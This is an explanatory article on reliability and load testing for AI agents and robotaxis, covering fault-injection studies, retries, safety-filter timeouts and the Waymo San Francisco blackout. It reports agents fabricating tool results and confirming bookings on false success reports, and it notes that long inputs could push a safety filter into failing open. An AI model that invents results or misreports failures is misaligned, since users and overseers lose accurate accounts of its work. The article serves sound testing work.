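An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a pass^8, the chance that all eight runs succeed, of 0.9^8, or about 43%. To reach a pass^8 of 90%, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single runs. Published results sometimes give pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. That figure is useful if somebody can pick the best of eight answers, but not if the agent is making a booking for a customer, who gets only one.

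The formula can mislead when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten. Its single-run success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%. Another agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, which gives it the same single-run success rate but a pass^8 of only 43%. Developers can keep the first agent away from the ten tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task. Teams therefore need to measure pass^k from repeated runs of each task rather than calculate it from the average success rate.

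If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. For example, with nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9 ÷ 45 = 20%. If all ten runs had succeeded, it would have been 100%. The estimate for a single task is therefore very noisy, and only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

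### Two studies in which faults did little harm

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per configuration. An ordinary program checked the final state, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat on the right flight. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than current models.

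In one experiment, Gupta compared types of fault at a setting where roughly 15–20% of tool calls failed. Each type had 80 runs.

| Fault | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 |
| Partial responses only | 78 of 80 |
| Mixed faults | 77 of 80 |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 |

Under a rate limit, a tool rejects requests because the agent has sent too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and describes agents abandoning tasks instead of waiting and trying again. This conclusion is plausible, but the gap between the best and worst rows is only four runs. If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five.

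Rewording the requests had a clearer effect. Gemini succeeded in about 155 of 160 runs with the original requests (96.9%) and about 141 of 160 with the most heavily altered ones (88.1%). Some of the altered requests also contained irrelevant details or corrections partway through, so not all of the drop comes from the rewording.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran a much larger test. They tried 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. Each task had five runs. A fault occurred on 20% of calls, and the researchers scored each model like this:

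fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, with a maximum of 1

Most models scored close to 1. The ratio doesn't reflect an agent's baseline success rate, so an agent that solves 30% of tasks both with and without faults gets a perfect score of 1.

The models were less consistent when the wording changed. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Most leading models coped well on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to the same few tools, while a small misreading on the open web can start a completely different search.

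Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors in the reworded requests. The filter described in the paper removes stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters, but it would not catch a version that left out a date. As in any metamorphic test, the correct result has to stay the same, so a person should read at least a sample of the reworded requests before the team blames the agent.

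### A study in which faults caused a collapse

To inject faults in realistic proportions, Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public collections of MCP tool software, then set MCP-Injector to match the reported faults. In the resulting mix, 91% of the faults were permanent and 71% were explicit errors.

They then tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination of model and framework ran 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of which had faults switched on. A language model graded the results from 0 to 10, and the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 when faults were on. In each combination, 88% to 97% of the runs with faults still produced an answer, so the main problem was bad answers rather than crashes.

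With faults, the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it completed 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. The 95% interval for the difference in the share kept is wide, from −0.39 to +0.37, so the test could have missed a useful benefit or a real disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models from several families and found that size did help a little. A tenfold increase in size went with 4.9 points more recovery from faults, compared with 17.9 points more success on tasks without faults.

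The design of the test explains much of the collapse. MCP-Injector selected a fault at the first tool call of a run. A permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool, so in most runs the agent had no working tool. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a language model can do from memory.

The grading also rewarded the wrong behaviour in some runs. One agent told the user that its map search was not working and offered to try another approach, but scored 0 on every measure. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, although it got a low mark for its use of tools. Tuning an agent to raise the main score could therefore produce one that guesses instead of reporting that its tools have failed.

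The mix of faults is also harsher than in normal use, because people report faults that keep happening but seldom report those that a second try fixes. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile rather than an estimate of how often tools fail.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Rabanser and colleagues found that faults hardly affected most models, while Iannillo and colleagues found that scores fell by 60%. The two tests exposed their agents to very different levels of disruption.

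In the Rabanser test, a fault occurred on 20% of calls, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix shows that the fault layer then retried the call itself, up to three times. These retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. The agent saw a fault only if all three failed:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The agent therefore saw a fault in only about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, it had about a 19% chance of seeing at least one, and calling the tool again would probably have worked.

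| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reached the agent | About 2% of calls | At least one in 88% of runs, and usually on every call |
| Persistence | The next call would probably work | 91% of the mix was permanent |
| Silent or malformed results | About 10% of faults | About 19% of faults |
| Scoring | Accuracy with faults compared with accuracy without | Grades from a language model, with little or no credit for an honest failure |
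| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Two from the gpt-oss family |

ToolMaze helps show which of these differences matter, because Zhu and colleagues gave the same nine models the same 400 tasks with different kinds of fault. They counted a run as a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. The table gives average recovery rates for runs in which the instructions warned the agent that tools might fail.

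| | Explicit error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Agents recovered from explicit errors less than half as often when the errors were permanent rather than transient. They recovered from transient errors about a third as often when the errors were silent rather than explicit. The Rabanser test used mostly transient, explicit errors, which are the easiest to recover from. The MCP-Injector test used mostly permanent errors and usually gave agents no alternative tool.

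Weak models are probably not the main reason for the collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in the Rabanser test, succeeded 71% of the time in ToolMaze without faults but only 26% on average with them, when given ordinary instructions. Still, none of these studies ran the same models under both the mild and the harsh faults, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each difference explains.

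Both results can therefore be correct. A product with good retry code may rarely expose its model to a brief outage but still fail badly when a password expires. A team that reads only the first study's 20% fault rate would greatly overestimate how hard the test was.

### Silent errors and invented answers

An agent can retry after an error message, but a silent error gives it no obvious reason to. The warning in ToolMaze helped some models a lot, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with transient silent errors from 7% to 43%, but MiniMax-M2.7's rate stayed at about 9%. A team should therefore test such a warning on its own model before relying on it.

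AI agents can be especially likely to make up results when a tool returns incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with working files, a database and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. The rate of correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%. In 6% to 26% of the runs with faults, the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained, and this rate reached 38% when the data was partial. Agents were more likely to admit failure when a tool rejected a request outright. How the agents failed depended more on the type of fault than on the model.

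Testing only with error messages would miss most of the ways a tool can fail. For a booking agent, testers should also cut a list of ten flights to four, return yesterday's prices, or leave out the currency. They should check both what the agent books and what it tells the user, because it might book the right flight by chance and still invent the baggage rules.

Ordinary software can turn some silent errors into visible ones. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites work in which a monitor attached a note to each bad result, naming the rule it had broken and the tools available for recovery. Success in ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The method works only if someone has written a suitable rule. A program can easily reject a fare of −£40, but a fare of £140 that should have been £240 would look normal.

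### Retrying an action that has already happened

Repeating a tool call is harmless when an agent is reading a flight list, but not when it is booking a flight. Suppose the agent sends a booking request and gets no reply. Either the request or the airline's confirmation may have been lost. If the agent retries, the customer may end up with two seats. If it assumes the booking worked, the customer may have none. If it stops, neither the agent nor the customer knows whether the flight was booked.

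The standard protection is *idempotency*, which means repeating a request has no further effect. The agent's software gives each action a unique key, and the airline's system ignores a second request with the same key.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this is enough. Xu recorded 96 language-model responses to 24 cases, such as adding an alert or updating a support ticket, and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. The tests included crashes, lost replies and repeated requests, with 7,513 runs on Windows and the same number on Linux. The model's choices were fixed in advance, so the results are about the software around the model. A separate record in the target system showed what had happened.

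The full version recorded each action before sending it, used unique keys, and checked with the target system after a crash whether the action had taken place (*reconciliation*). The results were the same on both platforms.

| Version | Actions repeated after a crash or repeated request | Outcomes left unknown after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
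| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The version without reconciliation never repeated an action, but after a crash it could not determine whether the action had happened. A customer would not be charged twice, but would not know whether they had a flight. This version would get a perfect score on a test that counts only duplicate bookings.

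Some actions are safer to repeat than others. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never changed a case's status twice, because the target system rejected the second request once the case no longer had its old status. Similarly, an airline's system could accept "change this booking from held to confirmed" only once but accept "create a booking" repeatedly. Testers should drop the reply to each type of action in a separate test.

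The protection slowed the software down. On Windows, the full version handled 3 actions a second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. When the testers stopped the full version from saving its own records properly, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Leaving actions unresolved may be right for payments, but it means that a full disk could stop the booking service.

The study is good evidence that preventing duplicates and recovering from a crash are separate problems. It does not show how often real agents make duplicate bookings, because Xu built all the versions and the target system, and the thousands of runs reuse the same 24 cases.

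### Whether the agent saw the contrary evidence

Suppose a tool reports that it has changed a flight when it has not, and the agent tells the customer that the change is complete. A tester can conclude that the agent ignored the evidence only if the agent saw the unchanged booking before it spoke to the customer.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checked the order of events in 1,191 runs with faults, using five models and simulated airline and shop services. One fault was a false report of success, which agents relied on in 101 of 141 runs in the main analysis.

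| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before relying on it | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

All 101 runs show that a false report can mislead an agent, but only 17 show an agent relying on the report despite having seen the evidence against it. He and colleagues recommend reporting how many runs could support each conclusion.

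The remedy also depends on whether the agent checks the booking. The model deepseek-v4-pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs and never saw the unchanged booking, so it is unclear from those runs how it would have treated the evidence. The obvious remedy is to make it check. Another model, gpt-5.6-luna, looked at the booking first in all 29 of its runs and made the mistake only once. When an agent checks and still gets it wrong, one remedy is a program that blocks any confirmation that does not match the booking.

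A small change in the tools can affect whether agents check what the tools report. When the researchers removed a cue to read the booking again, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none. The number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence too late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end. That is better than leaving the customer misinformed, but it does not fix the booking. A team should record separately whether the agent avoided the mistake, corrected what it had said, and fixed the booking.

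Using another language model to judge an agent's logs is risky. One judge, even when given a description of the injected fault, found the exact step of the agent's first mistake in only 49% of cases. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had received a false result but had not relied on it. Ordinary code can record when the agent read a booking, but where a model judges the agent's messages to the customer, people should check a sample of its decisions.

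### A test plan for a booking agent

A team could start from one of Gupta's tasks, booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The test database contains two flights, priced at 500 and 300. A program checks that there is exactly one confirmed booking, for Bob, on the cheaper flight.

The team writes 20 such requests with different routes, dates and passengers. It runs each of them eight times without faults and eight times with each of these faults:

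| Fault | Schedule | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Search times out | First call only | Retries and books the cheapest flight |
| Main search tool returns errors | Every call, but a backup search works | Switches after at most three failures and books the cheapest flight |
| Booking tool returns errors | Every call, with no alternative | Books nothing and tells the customer so |
| Search returns four flights but gives the total as ten | First call only | Searches again before booking |
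| Booking succeeds but the reply gets lost | First booking only | Ends with exactly one booking |
| Booking tool reports success but books nothing | First booking only | Checks the booking before telling the customer anything |

Including the fault-free runs, this makes 20 × 8 × 7 = 1,120 runs. The team also writes three new wordings of each request and tests them without faults, which adds 480 runs. If each run takes two minutes and ten can run at once, all 1,600 take a little over five hours.

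The team sets the pass marks before the first run. Without faults, it might require at least 18 of the 20 requests, in each wording, to succeed in all eight of their runs. With each fault, it might require at least 16 to do so. It should also allow no duplicate bookings or false confirmations in any run, because a high average success rate doesn't help a customer who arrives at the airport without a ticket.

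The team also checks the tests on two deliberately bad agents. The first repeats every failed call without checking whether the booking went through, so it should fail the test where the booking reply gets lost. The second always reports success, so it should fail the test where the booking tool is down.

Even if none of the 160 runs with a lost reply produces a duplicate booking, the true rate could be as high as about 1.9%, or about two duplicates a month for a service that loses 100 booking replies a month. The real uncertainty is larger because the 160 runs come from only 20 requests.

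Suppose the agent wrongly confirms a flight in 12 of the 160 runs in which the booking tool falsely reports success. The logs show that in nine of those 12 runs it never checked the booking, in two it checked too late, and in one it saw that the booking was missing but confirmed it anyway. The team could add ordinary code that looks up the booking after every reported success and blocks the confirmation if it doesn't exist. The team would then repeat all the tests and add one in which the tool for reading bookings times out.

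## Testing under high load

A system can pass every test under low load and become unsafe under high load, even though no part has broken. For example, a booking tool can time out because thousands of people are trying to book at once, not only because a tester forces it to. Load builds up in three places: on a car's own computer, on servers that run a model for many customers, and among the people who help when a system gets stuck.

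### What a late result costs in metres

A car keeps moving while its computer works, so any delay between the sensor reading and the response of the car's controls adds to the stopping distance. In the crossing example, the robotaxi had 12 metres to spare at 50 km/h, with one second allowed for confirming the detection and applying the brakes. Each further tenth of a second uses up 1.4 metres, so an extra delay of about 0.86 seconds would eliminate the margin.

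Engineers set a deadline for each result. Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and the computer misses 1% of its deadlines. If the misses are evenly spaced, the car loses one picture every ten seconds, which is usually harmless. If ten misses come in a row every 100 seconds, the car travels 14 metres each time without a new result. A test should report the longest run of misses as well as the percentage.

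In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) used the CARLA simulator to measure how delay affects a neural network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from one camera's images. They tested four versions of the network, with 12 drives for each combination of version and delay.

| Delay | Drives that finished the route | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|
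| Up to 100 ms | 92–100% | 0–25% |
| 200 ms | 0–8% | 83–100% |

At 150 ms, collisions had already risen sharply and fewer drives reached the end. With 12 drives, 8% is a single drive, but the difference between the two rows is far too large to be chance. A team that tested this car at 100 ms and assumed a gradual decline would badly misjudge its performance at 200 ms. The longer delays also came with fewer commands per second, so the experiment does not separate the effects of old information and infrequent steering. Other designs can tolerate more delay, especially those where the network produces a plan and a separate controller follows it.

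### Why the computer falls behind

Some processing steps, such as predicting the path of each pedestrian, take longer when there is more to process, while others take about the same time for every picture. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) measured these times on a roadside computer that combines information from several connected cars. Combining the information took 10 ms with no cars contributing and 114 ms with 22. Detection took about 25 ms and tracking about 17 ms, almost regardless of the number of cars contributing. Prediction took 50–80 ms, depending on how many objects the system was tracking.

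The researchers wanted the information to be no more than 300 ms old in 95% of cases. Two simpler ways of managing the work missed this target once more than 16 cars took part. Pedestrians and connected cars therefore load different parts of such a system, and testers should increase the number of each separately.

A second program on the same processor can also cause delays. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, ran two object detectors on one graphics processor. Sharing the processor raised the first detector's 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of its results arrive) by 30%, even though that detector had the higher priority. A high priority does not guarantee that a result will arrive on time, because a low-priority job that has already started can delay an urgent one and the two compete for memory.

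The researchers' remedy is to rank jobs by how little slack they have:

slack = time left before the deadline − work still to do

One scheduling method first runs the job with the least slack, which is the time left before its deadline minus the time needed to finish it. A job with 50 ms left and 40 ms of work has 10 ms of slack, so it runs before a job with 30 ms left and 5 ms of work, which has 25 ms of slack. On a self-driving bus with 11 chains of tasks, this method missed 61% fewer deadlines than the best earlier scheduler. It also lowers the priority of a job that has already missed its deadline. This leaves more time for other jobs, but testers should check what the vehicle does when the late job is pedestrian detection.

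The choice of scheduler, the software that decides when each program runs, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) ran a simulated version of the Autoware driving system on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Processing from the lidar to the collision check took 2.6 times as long with the default scheduler as with the researchers' own. That figure may not apply to a car, which has a much faster computer, but a team should repeat its timing tests after any change to the scheduler.

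### Timing the whole chain

The figure developers most often have is inference time, which is how long the model itself takes to run. It excludes the time needed to prepare the image, pass it between programs and wait for a free processor. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that for two neural networks, the total delay was much longer than the inference time and varied more, because the software had to convert each image before and after sending it.

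*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how this can change a decision. It compared six driving models for a real vehicle against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The highest-scoring model, DriveVA, met the deadline on median inference time while the vehicle was parked. When DriveVA drove the vehicle around a test loop, the median time from the newest camera image to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds over 622 plans. Another model, ReCogDrive, missed the deadline by 4 ms once the whole delay was counted. A third used two images for each plan, and the older one could be about two seconds old by the time the plan was ready. A pass criterion should therefore state which image the delay is measured from.

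To test its robotaxi, a team could timestamp every picture and trace it through to the brake command. It could then simulate the crossing with 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200 people nearby, while the car's computer runs its full normal workload, including recording and uploads. Some runs should use a hot computer, because processors slow down at high temperatures to prevent damage. The car might pass if 99.9% of pictures lead to a decision within 300 ms and no more than two in a row miss that deadline.

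The team should check what the software leaves out to save time. For example, a program that keeps only the nearest 50 objects will meet its deadline in a crowd, but it may ignore a child farther away who is running towards the road.

Processing smaller pictures is a more predictable way to save time. In experiments by Weng and Yun, reducing the width and height to 75% hardly affected how often the car left its lane, but it caused many more red-light violations because traffic lights are small. When the car switched to full-size pictures within 5 metres of a light, violations in one setting fell from 42 to 15. The researchers gave the software the lights' locations, which a real car could get from its map. A team that uses smaller pictures needs to test the system on small and distant objects, because an average score may barely change when detection of these objects gets worse.

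### Queues in front of a shared model

A served model runs on a provider's computers and answers requests from many customers. Requests wait in a queue when they arrive faster than the servers can process them. As load rises, the wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The table gives the standard result for one server that handles one request at a time, with random arrivals and an average of one second of work per request.

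| Share of time the server is busy | Average response time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 s | 9 s |
| 80% | 5 s | 23 s |
| 90% | 10 s | 46 s |
| 95% | 20 s | 92 s |

For a server that handles one request at a time, going from 90% to 95% busy means about 6% more requests but double the response time. Real servers process many requests together, so the figures differ, but they slow down in a similar way near full capacity.

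The slowest few per cent of calls matter a great deal for agents, which make many calls in one task. If 1% of calls are slow and an agent makes 50, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will be slow.

Retries can turn a small overload into a large one. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,200 new ones. If each customer's software retries a failed request up to ten times, as Claude Code does, and the service accepts attempts at random, the number of attempts would settle at about 6,650 a second, and one request in six would still fail. With only two retries, there would be about 2,200 attempts a second, and the same share of requests would fail. Longer pauses between attempts help only if demand soon falls below capacity, because later attempts may then succeed.

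A customer can also reach its own rate limit while the provider has spare capacity. Anthropic's service returns code 429 in that case and 529 when it is overloaded, and testers should simulate both. They should also check whether the main model and the safety filter share a rate limit, because heavy use of one could then block the other.

A common mistake in load testing is to let the test slow down along with the server. Suppose a test program waits for each answer and sends its next request a second later, and the server freezes for one minute of a ten-minute test. The program records one slow answer and about 540 fast ones, so the 99th percentile response time is low. Real customers would have kept sending requests during that minute. If the program instead sends a request every second, whether or not the last answer has arrived, it records 60 delayed answers out of 600, and the 99th percentile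 is nearly a minute.

The mix of requests also needs to be realistic. A thousand long contracts take up much more of a server's memory than a thousand short questions, because the server keeps the full text of each request in memory while it writes the answer.

### Answers that change with the load

Load on a server can change a model's answers as well as delay them. The server groups requests into batches to use its processors efficiently, and the size of each batch depends on how many requests are waiting. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the batch size can change that order. This usually has no visible effect, but if two possible next words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

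Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary. It sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order did not depend on how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

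Differences in output caused by batching matter when a request is close to the line between an answer and a refusal, or when an agent is choosing between two tools, though they are harmless in a biography. A safety test on an otherwise idle server covers only a few batch sizes, so testers should do some of the runs under heavy background traffic. They need repeated runs in any case, because random word choice probably causes more variation than batching in most products.

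A change in how a provider distributes requests can make an existing fault affect more of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August 2025, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, increased that share, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August. Some of the answers were worse, but customers received them at normal speed and with no error code, so a load test that recorded only speed and errors would have missed the fault. Anthropic said that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, and that its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

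Some products switch to a smaller model on purpose when the main one is busy. Suppose the main model gives an unsafe answer to 0.2% of requests and the smaller one to 2%. If 30% of requests at peak times go to the smaller model, the unsafe rate during those times is 0.74%, nearly four times the usual figure. If only 5% of the month's requests come at peak times, the monthly rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.23%, which few people would notice. Teams should therefore report safety results separately for busy periods.

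### When the safety filter is too slow

Many products send each request through a *safety filter*, a second model that looks for harmful content. Under high load, the filter may not check every request in time, so the product needs a rule for the unchecked ones. A filter that *fails open* lets them through, while one that *fails closed* blocks them.

Suppose 100,000 requests arrive in an hour and 100 of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, but 10% of all checks time out. For simplicity, assume it never flags a harmless request.

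| | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No timeouts | 5 | 0 |
| Timeouts, fails open | About 15 | 0 |
| Timeouts, fails closed | About 5 | 9,990 |

Failing open triples the number of harmful requests that get through. Failing closed prevents this but turns away a tenth of all customers, many of whom will try again and add to the load. The true figures could be worse than those in the table if most timeouts occur on long inputs and those inputs are more likely to contain harmful material. An attacker could also deliberately send long inputs to cause timeouts.

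Whether a system should wait for a slow filter depends on how much harm an error would do. An agent could keep reading files while the filter is slow, but wait for a completed check before it deletes or sends anything. Products that display an answer as the model writes it need a further test, because a filter that finishes late may block text that the user has already read.

The same failure can affect different parts of a service in different ways. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the internet company's own report, describes how an oversized data file disrupted its system for recognising automated visitors. The newer version of its software stopped working and returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked many people. Overload did not cause this outage, but a timeout could expose the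 same kind of difference.

To test a filter, a team can put a small program in front of it, like the layer used for tool faults, to delay the filter's replies by 100 ms, then by one second, then indefinitely. At each delay, the team can send a known set of harmful and harmless requests and count those that reach the model unchecked.

### Ramping up the load

A team should raise the load in steps and score safety at each one. For example, it could start at half the expected peak, move up to 150%, and stay at each level for 15 minutes. Among the background traffic it places 1,000 requests with known correct outcomes, half harmful and half harmless. Made-up results might look like this:

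| Load, as a share of the expected peak | 99th-percentile response | Requests rejected | Harmful requests answered, of 500 | Harmless requests refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 s | 0% | 5 | 6 |
| 100% | 7 s | 0.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 125% | 8 s | 2% | **31** | 7 |
| 150% | 8 s | 17% | **62** | 9 |
| Back to 50% | 4 s | 0% | **28** | 6 |

The service would pass at every load level if the team required only a response within ten seconds, but it stays fast partly because its filter is timing out and failing open. The last row shows that response times recover when the load falls but the filter does not, perhaps because it is still working through old requests. The team would have missed this if it had ended the test at the highest load.

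The team should set its safety limit before testing, such as no more than ten harmful requests answered at any load level up to 125%. It can then cap the traffic it accepts at the highest level that meets the limit. Above that level, rejecting requests with a clear error is safer than answering them without a check.

### The San Francisco blackout

The people who support an AI system can become overloaded too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction until somebody answers.

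Most of the figures come from filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car resumed driving by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. SFMTA's reply for the city adds records from the city's dispatchers and fire crews.

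| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
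| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking a fire engine's route and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff call again about the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports |

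The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them delayed public transport, including one vehicle that was held up for 41 minutes.

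The 96% figure does not show how long the cars stood still, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. A car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 40. The city had asked for the durations, but Waymo treats its detailed stoppage data as confidential. The 1,593 figure counts stops, including some with ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for help. It also does not show how many different cars stopped, although a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The summary also says that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's percentage.

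### Whose failure it was

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the problems to a backlog caused by a spike in confirmation requests, and says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In its filing, Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge" and argues that it raised no safety issue for the commission to address.

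The city responds that blackouts and earthquakes are certain to happen, so companies should plan for them. An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman called the jams an operational management failure and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him as saying that regulators should now demand proof that an earthquake would go better. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, rejected the idea that the blackout was an edge case, noting that California loses power all the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*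 (2025).

Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered that possibility but also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage would explain. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order.

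The accounts largely agree on the cause but disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen it. The city and Koopman have the stronger argument that it was foreseeable. Waymo knew that its cars requested help at dark traffic signals and that its fleet had grown, so it could have calculated the effect of a large blackout. By March 2026 the company had become more candid. At a city hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper said "absolutely we did not perform well" about the backlog, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

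### A queue of 800 cars

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly helpers can fall behind. A company has 800 cars in a blackout. Each car asks for help once every 7.5 minutes of driving and stops until it gets an answer. The company has 40 helpers who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 requests a minute.

If all 800 cars were driving, they would send 800 ÷ 7.5 = 107 requests a minute. The helpers cannot keep up, so a queue forms. Standing cars do not send new requests, and the queue stops growing when the cars still driving send exactly 80 a minute:

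cars driving = 80 × 7.5 = 600

cars standing = 800 − 600 = 200

time standing per request = 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5 minutes

Each request stops a car for 2.5 minutes, made up of two minutes of waiting and 30 seconds of help. If traffic gets worse and each car asks for help twice as often, once per 3.75 minutes of driving, then at 80 requests handled per minute only 80 × 3.75 = 300 cars are driving. The other 500 are stopped, for 6.25 minutes per request.

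The table compares some other changes. It assumes that requests arrive evenly, so the real queues would be somewhat longer.

| Situation | Cars driving | Cars standing | Time standing per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars | 600 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Twice as many requests per minute of driving | 300 | 500 | 6.25 minutes |
| Helpers take 60 seconds instead of 30 | 300 | 500 | 12.5 minutes |
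| Only 640 cars | 600 | 40 | 30 seconds |
| 80 helpers instead of 40 | 750 | 50 | 30 seconds |
| Half as many requests per minute of driving | 774 | 26 | 30 seconds |

A fleet of 640 cars has as many cars driving as a fleet of 800, because the extra 160 only wait in the road. Withdrawing cars therefore need not reduce service much, but it has to happen quickly because most of the queue forms within 15 minutes. In San Francisco, the suspension came about 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

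Testing a single vehicle could not reveal this failure. With the same 40 helpers on duty, one car on a test track would wait 30 seconds at each dark signal and then drive on correctly every time. The failure appears only when hundreds of cars send requests to the same helpers at once, so software that is safe in a fleet of 100 can block traffic across a city in a fleet of 800.

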